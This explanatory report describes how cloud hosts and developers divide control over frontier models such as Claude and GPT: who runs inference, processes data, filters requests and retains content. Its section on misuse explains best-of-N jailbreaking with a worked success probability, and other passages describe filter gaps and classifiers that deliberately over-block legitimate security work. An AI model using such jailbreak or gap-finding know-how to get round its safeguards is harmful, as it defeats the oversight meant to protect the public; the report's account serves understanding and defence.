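# Who controls a frontier AI model at runtime when a third-party cloud serves it

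## What runs on whose machines when a cloud company serves another company's model?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. Few companies train them. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models, Claude and GPT, directly, but many businesses prefer to buy it from a cloud company they already have a contract with. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access through Amazon Bedrock, and Microsoft through Microsoft Foundry on its Azure cloud. Google Cloud's equivalent, long called Vertex AI, is now Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (ERP Today, *Managed Claude on Google Cloud Shows the Model-Governance War Is Heating Up*). Anthropic's technical documentation shortens the new name to Agent Platform, while its contract terms still use Vertex AI.

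Each such sale has three parties. The developer trained the model, the host is the cloud company through whose platform it is sold, and the customer is the organisation that sends it requests, often to build its own product. Between them, they can filter the model's inputs and outputs, change its version, retire it and take it out of service. Which party can do which depends largely on whose staff run the software that produces the answers and whose computers it runs on, which the product names tend to obscure.

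### Weights, inference and the path of a request

A trained model consists of its weights, the many billions of numbers that training adjusts. A company can copy the weights like any other data, and a copy works without any connection to the original.

Inference means running the model to answer a request. Serving software loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips and splits the customer's text into tokens, which are short pieces of words. It then computes which tokens are likely to come next, adds one of them to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Anyone who has the weights, suitable serving software and enough chips can do this without the developer's help.

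Customers never have direct access to the weights. They send requests to an endpoint, a network address where the service receives them. Many services also run safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers for dangerous or forbidden material and can block them. A classifier is a separate program from the model, so some company has to run it too.

Suppose that a bank's software asks Claude Opus 5.5, through Bedrock, to summarise a contract. The software sends a Bedrock endpoint the text of the contract, the name of the model, a limit on the length of the answer and credentials that AWS issued. AWS checks the credentials and counts the request against the bank's quota, which is 2 million input tokens a minute by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*. If the bank chose the global endpoint, AWS can run the request in any of its regions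 with capacity. For a 10 percent higher price, the bank can name a single region instead. Serving software in the selected region runs the model on the text. Classifiers, where the service has them, examine the incoming request or the outgoing answer. The answer returns through the endpoint, and AWS records the call in its logging services and adds the cost to the bank's bill.

Requests to the other services follow much the same path, but a different company may stand behind each step.

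### Services that the host operates

Bedrock is the best-documented case of a host running another company's model. AWS's *Data protection* explains that in each region AWS keeps one "Model Deployment Account" for every developer whose models it sells. An account here is a walled-off set of computing resources with its own access rules. After a developer delivers its model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software into the account. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts. Developers have no access to them, so they cannot reach Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and answers.

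Anthropic likewise says that Bedrock runs on infrastructure that AWS manages, with "zero operator access", meaning that Anthropic's staff cannot access the machines that run inference. Customers with a problem contact AWS Support. They can request a quota of up to 5 million input tokens a minute "without additional Anthropic approval", which implies that Anthropic still has a say over larger quotas.

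Bedrock has two endpoints for Claude, an older one that uses AWS's own request format and a newer one that uses Anthropic's. At least for recent models, they differ only in format. Requests for Claude Opus 5 go to the same infrastructure through either endpoint, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)*, and AWS operates both endpoints.

Google's service divides duties in almost entirely the same way. Google operates the service, which Anthropic's documentation now labels "Google managed". According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google also sets the quotas, sends the invoice, governs how data is handled and sets the dates when models retire. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* names Google as the data processor, a term from data protection law for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf.

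There is less public evidence about the machines behind Google's service. Anthropic's guide to the Google-managed service describes no equivalent of AWS's deployment account and does not promise zero operator access. The nearest equivalent is a clause in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which describes Bedrock and Vertex AI as environments that AWS and Google host and manage. It states that the technology Anthropic supplies gives it no access to a customer's instance on either cloud or to the content there. This is narrower than AWS's statement, which rules out any developer access to the serving accounts. Google probably also holds a copy of the weights on machines that Anthropic's staff do not administer, since it could hardly operate the service otherwise, but the arrangements for copying the weights and restricting access to them are documented only for AWS.

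In the same terms, Anthropic disclaims responsibility for both cloud platforms and warns that changes to them may materially affect the customer's use of Claude.

### Services that the developer operates

In Microsoft Foundry, by contrast, Anthropic operates every Claude model as a service, and the customer chooses only where it runs. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists two options, "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic".

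Under the Azure option, Anthropic runs the inference on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft supplies the buildings, networks and chips (Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra systems when the option launched in mid-2026) and handles login and billing. Microsoft says that Anthropic operates the inference, processes the data and is the "SLA provider". An SLA, or service-level agreement, is a contractual promise about how reliably a service will run. Anthropic processes prompts and answers on Azure and stores any content it retains there, but it keeps safety classifier scores, identifiers and usage data on its own systems outside Azure.

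With the "Hosted on Anthropic" option, inference runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure and Microsoft only sells the service. The customer still finds the model in Microsoft's catalogue, logs in with Microsoft credentials and pays through the Azure Marketplace. This was the original form of Claude in Foundry, formerly called the "Foundry Preview", according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. All 18 Claude models in Foundry are available on Anthropic's infrastructure, but only seven are available on Azure. Those seven include none from Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable lines.

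AWS also offers a developer-operated service, Claude Platform on AWS, which is easy to confuse with Bedrock. When it opened on 11 May 2026, AWS (2026) described it as operated by Anthropic, with customer data processed "outside the AWS security boundary". AWS supplies the login, access controls and billing. Its gateway checks the customer's credentials, creates a signed identity token and forwards the token to Anthropic, so AWS remains in the path of the request but doesn't run the model.

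Where this service runs depends on when the customer's workspace (a subdivision of its account) was created. For workspaces created since 18 September 2026, Anthropic uses AWS infrastructure to process requests, run inference and store content, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. This closely resembles Foundry's Azure option. For older workspaces, Anthropic may do all of this outside AWS, which is closer to Foundry's "Hosted on Anthropic" option. Anthropic runs the inference in both cases. Because Anthropic rents and administers the machines, they can be in an AWS data centre but outside the boundary within which AWS is responsible for security.

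Anthropic and AWS describe their data-processing roles slightly differently. Anthropic says that it is the processor of prompts and answers and that AWS handles only billing and identity records. AWS's comparison of the two services lists both companies as data processors for Claude Platform on AWS and only AWS for Bedrock. The descriptions are compatible if AWS handles only those records, but a customer who needs certainty would have to check the contracts. Anthropic advises organisations that must have AWS as the sole processor to use Bedrock.

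In October 2026, Google added a service of this type, an "Anthropic-managed" option alongside the existing Google-managed one (Gerstenhaber, 2026, *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*). Anthropic operates the service, inference runs on Google Cloud, and Google bills the customer. All three hosts now sell a Claude service that Anthropic operates on the host's own machines.

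### Microsoft's licence and OpenAI's arrival on other clouds

OpenAI's models reach Azure customers on a different legal basis. Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property and runs the GPT models itself through Azure OpenAI, which it now lists as part of Foundry. Foundry's catalogue therefore contains GPT models that Microsoft operates and Claude models that Anthropic operates. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* reported in mid-2026 that this difference was an obstacle for European companies. Data sent to the GPT models stayed within Azure's trust boundary, and customers could keep processing inside the European Union. Claude had no European data zone, and one consultant reported that a large Dutch bank had refused to allow Claude through Foundry for that reason. The evidence is a handful of comments from practitioners, but it shows that some buyers consider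 which company runs the inference as well as which company bills them.

In spring 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI amended the licence. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI may now serve all its products through any cloud provider, but they still ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the capabilities they need.

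Azure OpenAI looks much like Bedrock in that the host, not the developer, operates the inference. They differ in the host's right to serve the models. Microsoft's licence covers OpenAI's models and products in general and has a fixed end date years away, so Microsoft does not need OpenAI to decide separately to offer each model on Azure.

The amendment allowed OpenAI to offer its models on AWS. They entered a limited preview on Bedrock on 28 April 2026. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 became generally available there on 1 June, about a month after the Microsoft deal changed, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The three GPT-5.6 models followed on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra on 8 September, according to Amazon (2026). Amazon also says customers can use GPT-6 Astra without agreeing to share their data with OpenAI.

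OpenAI's models in Bedrock are host-operated, like Claude. AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026) says that GPT-5.5 runs on "the Bedrock next-generation inference engine", whereas the description of Bedrock's deployment accounts says that AWS copies the developer's own inference software. Both can be true if AWS's engine surrounds or replaces parts of the developer's code. It is unclear how much of the serving software comes from each company, which matters when something goes wrong in that software.

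OpenAI's arrangement with Google Cloud is even less clear. Google put three GPT models into private preview on 21 October 2026, on dedicated Google infrastructure. Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026) noted that neither company said at launch who operates the serving software day to day.

### One model under several arrangements

The table lists the services whose operator is known. Microsoft explicitly names an SLA provider for Claude on Azure. The other entries in the last column are inferred from who operates each service and, for Claude on Bedrock and the Google-managed service, also from Anthropic's disclaimer.

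| Service | Who runs inference, and where | Who processes prompts and answers | Who bills | Who answers for uptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS, on AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS (inferred) |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google, on Google Cloud | Google | Google | Google (inferred) |
| GPT models in Amazon Bedrock | AWS, on AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS (inferred) |
| GPT models in Azure OpenAI, under licence | Microsoft, on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft (inferred) |
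| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic, on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic, on Google Cloud | Anthropic | Google | Anthropic (inferred) |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic, on AWS for workspaces created since 18 September 2026; possibly elsewhere for older ones | Anthropic; AWS also lists itself | AWS | Anthropic (inferred) |
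| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic, on its own infrastructure | Anthropic | Microsoft | Anthropic (inferred) |

Neither the invoice nor the model's name shows who runs the model. The host sends the bill in every row, and a customer can reach Claude Opus 5.5 by two routes on each of the three clouds. Anthropic operates four of these six routes. The two AWS routes, Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS, use separate pools of machines, and Anthropic suggests that customers can use one as a fallback for the other. Each time a customer's software switches between them, the operator, the data processor and the applicable terms change.

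The routes also differ in what the model can do, because a modern AI service includes software besides the weights. Bedrock and the Google-managed service both lack Anthropic's code execution tool, which lets Claude run programs in a sealed environment, and its Files API, which stores documents between requests. Claude Platform on AWS gets most new features without separate integration work, since Anthropic operates both that service and its own direct one. But Foundry's Azure option, which Anthropic also operates, lacks both code execution and file storage, so the operator's identity does not explain every gap. Some of the supporting systems evidently have to be rebuilt for each host's machines.

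In Foundry, customers use a menu labelled "Model version" to choose whose machines run a Claude model. Each model appears once in Microsoft's catalogue, however many hosting options it has. Claude Opus 5.5 runs on Microsoft's machines by default, while the only available version of Claude Fable 5.2 runs on Anthropic's. Customers reach both at an Azure address, and a customer who switches a model's hosting within the same Foundry resource keeps the same endpoint and login.

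## Who filters the requests and the answers?

A request to Claude can go unanswered for three reasons. The model may decline because Anthropic trained it to. One of Anthropic's safety classifiers may block the request or cut the answer short. A separate filter on the cloud host's side may also do either of these things. An end user may see little difference, but different companies control these safeguards, so a customer who wants to undo a mistaken block has to know which safeguard caused it.

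### Trained refusals and the developer's classifiers

During training, the developer teaches a model to refuse certain requests. This behavior is part of the weights, so every copy of the model has it, and no host or customer has a setting that turns it off. Customers can influence it somewhat through their instructions to the model, but only the developer can change the trained behavior itself, by training the model further. Trained refusals are also hard to monitor because they are ordinary text with no code to mark them, so a person or a program has to read the answer to know that the model refused.

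A developer can retrain its classifiers without changing the model. Anthropic attaches classifiers to its recent models, from Claude Haiku 5.5 up to the Fable line. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that when a classifier blocks a request, the customer's software receives a response marked as a refusal, usually with one of five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to make the model print its internal reasoning, and other breaches of Anthropic's usage policy. The category for competing models enforces a restriction in Anthropic's commercial terms, so the classifiers protect Anthropic's business as well as the public.

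Anthropic decides how strict the classifiers are. For Claude Fable 5, it sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It aims to block "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). "Low-risk dual use" covers work that more often helps defenders, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction of them as a "safety margin" against letting more dangerous ones through. Benign work, such as debugging, sometimes falls within the margin too. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted that this would block more harmless requests.

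Customers cannot turn off the classifiers, but Anthropic can give selected customers a less restricted version of the model. When Fable 5 launched, AWS described Claude Mythos 5 as the same model without Fable's limits, available only to a small group of vetted customers. Anthropic also controls this access on other companies' clouds. Microsoft tells Foundry customers that Anthropic alone decides who gets access to Mythos.

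On host-operated services, Anthropic writes the classifiers but probably does not run them. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* mentions filters "shipped directly with Anthropic's models", which suggests that Google receives them along with the weights. Anthropic likely doesn't run them on Bedrock either, since its staff cannot access the machines. Who runs the classifiers affects who learns of a block. The customer receives the refusal on every platform, and in Foundry, Anthropic also keeps flagged content for its own review. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS may review flagged Fable 5 traffic on Bedrock but does not share it with Anthropic.

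### The filters that hosts supply

Customers can build their own filters with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. AWS applies no guardrail to Claude until the customer sets one up. A guardrail checks both requests and answers, and a customer can have several for different applications. AWS advertises that guardrails help customers block up to 88 percent of harmful multimodal content, such as text combined with images.

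The customer chooses a guardrail's settings, but AWS supplies the models that do the checking. AWS updates those models automatically and advises customers to keep testing their guardrails, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. A guardrail can therefore start treating the same text differently without any change by the customer.

Large organisations can take the decision away from individual teams. Since April 2026, a central security team has been able to enforce one guardrail on every Bedrock request from all its organisation's accounts (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). If a team adds a guardrail for its own application, both apply. Where they set the same control differently, the stricter setting applies (AWS, *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements*).

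Azure's content filters are on by default for the models they cover. Microsoft checks prompts and answers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and by default flags anything of medium severity or above. Customers can adjust these thresholds. Microsoft also checks prompts for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and answers for protected text and code. Microsoft's guide labels the low threshold "least restrictive", which appears to be a mistake, because a filter that flags everything from low severity upwards flags the most content.

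Customers need Microsoft's approval to switch a filter off. In late 2025, Microsoft accepted applications for full control over filtering only from "managed customers" and was not admitting any new ones. For models on Azure's serverless endpoints, however, customers can disable the filtering themselves.

Azure's guardrail system covers models "sold by Azure", which include GPT and some models from other developers. Claude is not among them. Customers buy it through the Azure Marketplace as a partner's model, and Microsoft classes it as a non-Microsoft product. In May 2026, Microsoft stated that Foundry "doesn't provide built-in content filtering for Claude models" at deployment and told customers to configure their own. In the same month, Microsoft also described its default settings as applying to all models except audio ones, which seems to contradict the statement about Claude. The statement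 about Claude is the better guide because it is more specific and fits the "sold by Azure" rule.

Claude in Foundry was still in preview at that time, and the option to run it on Azure's machines came later. That option probably changes nothing here, because Anthropic operates the service and customers still buy it through the Marketplace. Customers who want Microsoft's filtering for Claude can send the text separately to Azure AI Content Safety, which provides the classifiers used by the built-in filters.

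Google's equivalent, Model Armor, is off until the customer enables it. It screens for harmful content, malicious links, sensitive data, jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to hijack the model that reads it. Customers can set it to block such material or only report it. Its built-in connection to Google's AI platform covers only Gemini, Google's own models, according to Google Cloud.

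To use Model Armor to screen Claude's prompts and answers, a customer has to send the traffic through another Google product, such as Agent Gateway or Apigee, or write software that calls Model Armor directly. With direct calls, Model Armor only reports what it finds, and the customer's software has to do any blocking. The default quota is 1,200 checks a minute for each project, so an application that checks every prompt and every answer reaches the limit at 600 exchanges a minute.

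| Safeguard | Who writes it | Who can tune it | Who can switch it off | Who learns that it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer | The developer; customers slightly, through instructions | Nobody, short of further training | Whoever reads the answer |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, which can grant access to Mythos | The customer and the company that operates the service |
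| Bedrock Guardrails | AWS supplies the checking models | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| Azure content filters | Microsoft | The customer | The customer, in most cases with Microsoft's approval | The customer |
| Model Armor | Google | The customer | The customer | The customer, through its logs or its own software |

### A blocked request on Bedrock

Suppose a security tester at a bank asks Fable 5, through Bedrock, for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to use against one of the bank's own servers. If the bank has a guardrail, it also checks the request. Even if the request passes, Anthropic counts exploit development as high-risk dual use and intends to block it, including for legitimate purposes like this one, until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

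When Anthropic's classifier blocks a request, Bedrock returns a response with the status code 200, which normally means success, and gives "refusal" as the reason the answer stopped, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. The response also names the category, such as "cyber". Monitoring software that counts only errors will miss these refusals. AWS advises customers to plan for refusals as a main type of response, because Fable 5 refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models.

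The bank's software decides what happens next. It can show the refusal to the tester or send the same conversation to a less capable model, such as Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic matches its safeguards to each model's capability, so it may allow Opus 4.8 to answer a request that it considers too risky for Fable 5. Opus 4.8 may still refuse because of its own training. Anthropic supplies a software library that automates the retry but runs on the customer's side. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* had recommended a similar approach for that model, with the older Sonnet 4 as the fallback.

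Anthropic decides whether Fable 5 may answer a request, and the customer decides whether another model gets it after a refusal. On Bedrock, AWS documents only a refusal followed by a retry from the customer, although its launch announcement stated that harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health would "fall back to receive a response from Opus 4.8 instead". On Anthropic's own service, that can happen within a single request if the customer turns on server-side fallback. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* stated that this feature was not available on Bedrock, Vertex AI or Foundry. Anthropic has since added it to the new Anthropic-managed service on Google Cloud, but Foundry still lacks it.

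If the classifier blocks the exploit request before Fable 5 produces any output, the bank pays nothing for that attempt, but the request still counts against its rate limit under Anthropic's rules. If the classifier interrupts an answer partway through, the bank pays for the input and for the output so far. A retry is billed as a separate request at Opus 4.8's price.

Services can store a processed copy of earlier messages, called a prompt cache, so that customers do not pay full price for the same text at every turn. Opus 4.8 cannot use Fable 5's cache and must build its own, which adds to the cost of a long conversation. To offset this cost, Bedrock can attach a one-time credit to the refusal, according to AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*. The bank's software must redeem the credit within five minutes and send the same conversation unchanged. If the credit fails, the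 software can retry without it at the normal price.

Anthropic and AWS state different billing rules for biology refusals. Anthropic charges for them even when the classifier acts before any output, and it states that its billing rules apply on every platform. AWS states in its description of Fable 5 that all refusals before inference begins are free, with no exception for biology. A Bedrock customer would have to check its bill to see which rule AWS applies. Anthropic charges for refusals to deter people from probing its safeguards at scale, and only in categories where it measures few false positives. Cyber refusals remain free, which suggests that the cyber classifier blocks more legitimate work.

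### Checks for child sexual abuse images

AWS and Google also run a check that neither the customer nor the developer sets up. AWS looks for apparent child sexual abuse material in images that customers send to Bedrock or receive from it. If it detects any, it may block the request and return a 400 error. It may also store the image, review it to confirm what it shows, and report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or another authority.

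Google's check applies to every Anthropic model it hosts and is separate from Anthropic's classifiers. It examines only the images in requests. Leaving out the answers makes little difference for Claude, which answers in text. When Google blocks a request, it returns the success code 200 with a message about prohibited content, in Google's format rather than Anthropic's. Software that looks only for Anthropic's refusal marker would miss the block. Neither AWS nor Google describes a setting that turns off its check.

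### Grok on Azure

The Grok models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are an example of a host adding filters to a model with weaker safeguards. Grok was known for an unfiltered tone, and Digital Watch's *Microsoft brings Grok AI to Azure* noted that it had been criticised for undressing women in photos and referring to conspiracy theories. Microsoft added Grok 3 to its catalogue in May 2025. *Microsoft Adds Musk’s Grok Models to Azure AI Foundry, Risks OpenAI’s Disapproval* (Jackson, 2025) reported that Microsoft would run the model on its own infrastructure and bill customers for it.

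Grok 4 followed later that year, after Microsoft and xAI had spent about a month on safety work. Microsoft turned its content filters on by default, according to its *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*. Its tests had found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and offered in the same way. Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025) warned customers that the model scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks and was more likely to produce harmful content.

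Azure's filters can stop some of that content from reaching a user, but they don't change the model's tendencies. Microsoft acknowledged that Grok 4 might produce kinds of harm that the filters did not cover. It told customers to add safety instructions alongside the filters and to run their own tests before deploying the model. Microsoft did not compare Grok 4's answers on Azure with those on X, Musk's social network, so the size of the filters' effect is unknown.

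Grok 4 came with Microsoft's filters switched on, while Claude in the same catalogue had none from Microsoft. Microsoft applies the same default to the other models it sells directly, so Grok's poor test results do not fully explain the difference.

### When several filters apply

Each filter blocks some legitimate requests, and these mistakes add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a bank's guardrail wrongly blocks 2 percent of legitimate requests and Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks 5 percent. If the mistakes are unrelated, the share of legitimate requests that fail is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or about 6.9 percent. The bank can loosen its guardrail to remove some of these failures, but it has to ask for help with the rest.

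A harmful request has to get past both filters, but this helps only if both cover the same harm. Azure's default settings cover hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and have no category for exploit code or dangerous biology. Anthropic's named categories include those two, and leave most of Azure's subjects to a general category or to the model's training. A customer who puts Azure's filters in front of Claude therefore gains some extra protection against violent content but little against cyberattacks.

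Gaps can also open when a customer assumes that another party is covering a risk. A company that switches an application from GPT to Claude within Foundry loses Azure's default filters, even though it still uses the same cloud and is billed by the same supplier. Something similar can happen on Google Cloud, where a customer can use Model Armor's "floor settings" to set minimum protection for a whole project, as Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes. On the AI platform, those settings protect Gemini, so an application that switches to Claude loses the screening unless the customer adds it another way.

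On Azure, a guardrail on an agent (a system that uses a model to carry out tasks with software tools) completely replaces the one on the underlying model. If the agent's guardrail has no violence check on tool calls, for example, Azure does not scan them for violence, even if the model's guardrail includes that check. On Bedrock, by contrast, application teams can add their own restrictions but cannot remove those set by an organisation-wide guardrail.

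The same model can also have different filters on different platforms. On 6 August 2026 Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on its own apps and developer platform, with Bedrock, Vertex AI, Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS "to follow". In the meantime, a biology question could pass the filter on one platform and be blocked on another. Anthropic itself operates two of the platforms left for later, Foundry's Claude service and Claude Platform on AWS, so the update was staggered even across the services Anthropic runs.

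These differences can affect the results of safety tests. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, can use Anthropic's server-side fallback, but on Bedrock, Vertex AI and Azure it ignores that setting and gives a warning. A tester who sends the same blocked request to Fable 5 by two routes could record an answer from Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's own service and a refusal on Bedrock.

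## What can the developer see of how its model is used?

On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the developer ordinarily doesn't see prompts or answers. AWS keeps developers out of the accounts where their models run, and Anthropic's terms state that its technology doesn't give it access to customers' content on either cloud. The terms now make an exception for what Anthropic calls "Covered Models", its most capable models. In the summer of 2026, AWS and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of what that exception meant on Bedrock.

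Developers receive some information about use. According to an older copy of Anthropic's terms for Bedrock, AWS sends Anthropic usage data, including notifications about volume, so that Anthropic can check compliance with its usage policy and see how the service performs. This data excludes customers' content. AWS may also tell Anthropic what metadata it finds attached to Bedrock requests by some Anthropic products, such as the programming tool Claude Code, according to a copy of AWS's service terms kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policies. Anthropic can therefore estimate how much of its Bedrock traffic comes from Claude Code, but it cannot see what code people are writing.

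Many organisations chose Bedrock because of this isolation. Organisations that handle personal data usually have to account for every company that processes it, including sub-processors, which are suppliers that handle data on behalf of another supplier. They do not have to account for a developer that never receives the data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that the guarantee of isolation got Bedrock through procurement, legal review and security questionnaires. An American hospital needs a contract called a business associate agreement with any company that handles patient records for it. A hospital that had one with AWS could use Claude on Bedrock without negotiating another with Anthropic.

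Anthropic's terms for Bedrock customers also forbid it to train models on customers' content, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Isolation makes that promise easier to trust, since Anthropic cannot train on data it does not have.

### Misuse that shows only across many requests

The same isolation hides misuse from the developer. Until June 2026, AWS used only automated systems to look for abuse on Bedrock and stated that no person reviewed the traffic or had access to it. Anthropic's classifiers could block a plainly harmful request, but Anthropic argues that some attacks become visible only when someone examines many requests together.

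Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* includes the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation had a 0.5 percent chance of getting past the safeguards (an invented figure) and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts would be 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92 percent. Almost by definition, the classifier does not flag the successful attempt. The hundreds of near-identical failures would reveal the attack, but only if a system keeps them long enough to compare them.

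Espionage and extortion campaigns raise a similar problem, because an attacker can divide the work into small tasks and spread them over several sessions and accounts. Stolen company credentials do too, because a thief who uses them to write software sends requests much like those of the company's own programmers, and only a change in the pattern of requests reveals the theft. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse over the preceding months, including cases with stolen enterprise credentials. It doesn't give the number of these cases or say how many were found through retained data, so the argument for retaining data rests mainly on reasoning.

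### From sharing with Anthropic to review by AWS

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and designated it a Covered Model. From that day, the company required all prompts to Covered Models, and the models' answers, to be kept for 30 days on every platform. This rule overrode zero data retention, a setting under which the service stores nothing after answering a request.

To use Fable 5 on Bedrock, customers had to switch on a new mode, `provider_data_share`. AWS said in its launch post that Anthropic required both retention and human review, and warned customers who opted in that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". The June version of AWS's *Data retention* stated that AWS shared with Anthropic the prompts to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models' answers. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that AWS also changed its contract between 2 and 10 June to require customers to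 consent to the transfer of their content and metadata to Anthropic for abuse detection.

Other statements from the same month suggested the opposite. AWS (2026) promised in a product notice that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure". Under Anthropic's retention policy, which took effect on 9 June, retained data from Bedrock also stays in AWS.

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, noticed the contradiction within a day. In Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, he suggested that both accounts could be true if the data is stored at AWS and Anthropic's classifiers scan it there, with a few approved reviewers able to read it. Anthropic's contract allows this, though that isn't evidence that Anthropic has reviewed any data. The contract's section on Covered Models gives Anthropic the right to retain and review the traffic, and provides that Anthropic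 will process data from Bedrock and Vertex AI on the customer's behalf.

By early September, AWS had dropped sharing. When it launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September, AWS required a different mode, `aws_review`, under which content stays within AWS's own boundary and Amazon staff carry out the human review. On 7 September, AWS (2026) described `provider_data_share` as "legacy" and stated that Bedrock does not share customers' data with the developer. AWS also removed a sentence from its service terms by which customers who consented instructed it to transfer their content to Anthropic, but it kept the requirement for consent. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates the removal to between 21 August and 2 September.

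The exact date of the switch is uncertain. In a summer discussion on AWS re:Post, *Amazon Bedrock does the EU Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5 inference profile*, a customer still listed only three modes, without `aws_review`. AWS's change log for its Bedrock guide has no entry for either mode up to 24 August.

It is also unknown whether Anthropic received any Bedrock customer's content before the switch. It could have received some from 9 to 12 June, and again from 1 July, when Fable 5 returned to Bedrock after a suspension, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). In June, AWS said that it shared the content of anyone who opted in, while Anthropic's policy placed the data in AWS throughout. The November version of AWS's *Data retention* states that Bedrock does not share content with model providers "today", but not that it never did. The public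 documents are consistent with AWS having announced a transfer system that it never used, or having used one for two months and then turned it off.

The two companies' current documents still differ. AWS says it keeps Fable content for "up to" 30 days, whereas the November version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires "at least" 30 days on every platform and allows longer storage for safety investigations or legal reasons. *Covered Models* also refers to "Anthropic-held data retention", but AWS now holds the data on Bedrock, so AWS's account is probably the better guide to current practice there.

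AWS's pages are inconsistent about how much its staff may read. AWS says in its retention guide that it may review any Fable request, but its abuse-detection policy limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged.

### Retention modes on Bedrock

AWS now ranks its four retention modes from the least to the most permissive:

`none` < `default` < `aws_review` < `provider_data_share`

Under the `none` mode, AWS writes no prompts or answers to persistent storage. Under `default`, each model's policy applies, so AWS may keep content to look for abuse, but the developer does not receive it. Under `aws_review`, AWS staff may also read the content. AWS still accepts the old `provider_data_share` mode but now treats it as `aws_review`.

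A customer can choose a mode for an account or for one project within it. AWS uses the project's setting if there is one, otherwise the account's, and if neither is set, the model's default. Each model has a minimum mode, and a customer can use the model only if the mode in force is at or above that minimum. Each setting applies to a single AWS region.

Imagine a law firm that has set data retention to `none` for its account in a US region, because its client files are confidential. One of its developers creates a project without a retention setting, so AWS applies the account's. The developer then asks Fable 5 to review some code. Fable 5 requires at least `aws_review`, which is two steps above `none`, so AWS blocks the request rather than quietly storing the firm's data. On Bedrock's newer endpoint, the model list marks Fable 5 as "unavailable" and gives the retention mode as the reason.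 On the older endpoint, the request fails with a validation error.

The firm can solve this by setting that one project to `aws_review` and leaving the rest of the account on `none`. This works only on the newer endpoint, because the older one has no projects. To use Fable 5 through the older endpoint, the firm would have to change the setting for its whole account in that region.

Even after an account-wide change, AWS would not store everything. The mode sets the maximum retention the customer permits, and each model's own requirement determines what AWS keeps. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts `none`, so AWS does not keep its traffic under any setting. AWS's June guide was inconsistent about this. According to one passage, AWS retained Opus 4.8 data; according to another, it would not retain the model's response when Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 after a refusal. The November version removes the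 contradiction for ordinary requests. If the firm's software retries a refused Fable request on Opus 4.8, AWS can therefore hold the refused request for 30 days and keep no record of Opus 4.8's answer.

AWS stores the retained copy in the region that processed the request, so a customer who lets AWS send requests to any region may have content retained in several countries.

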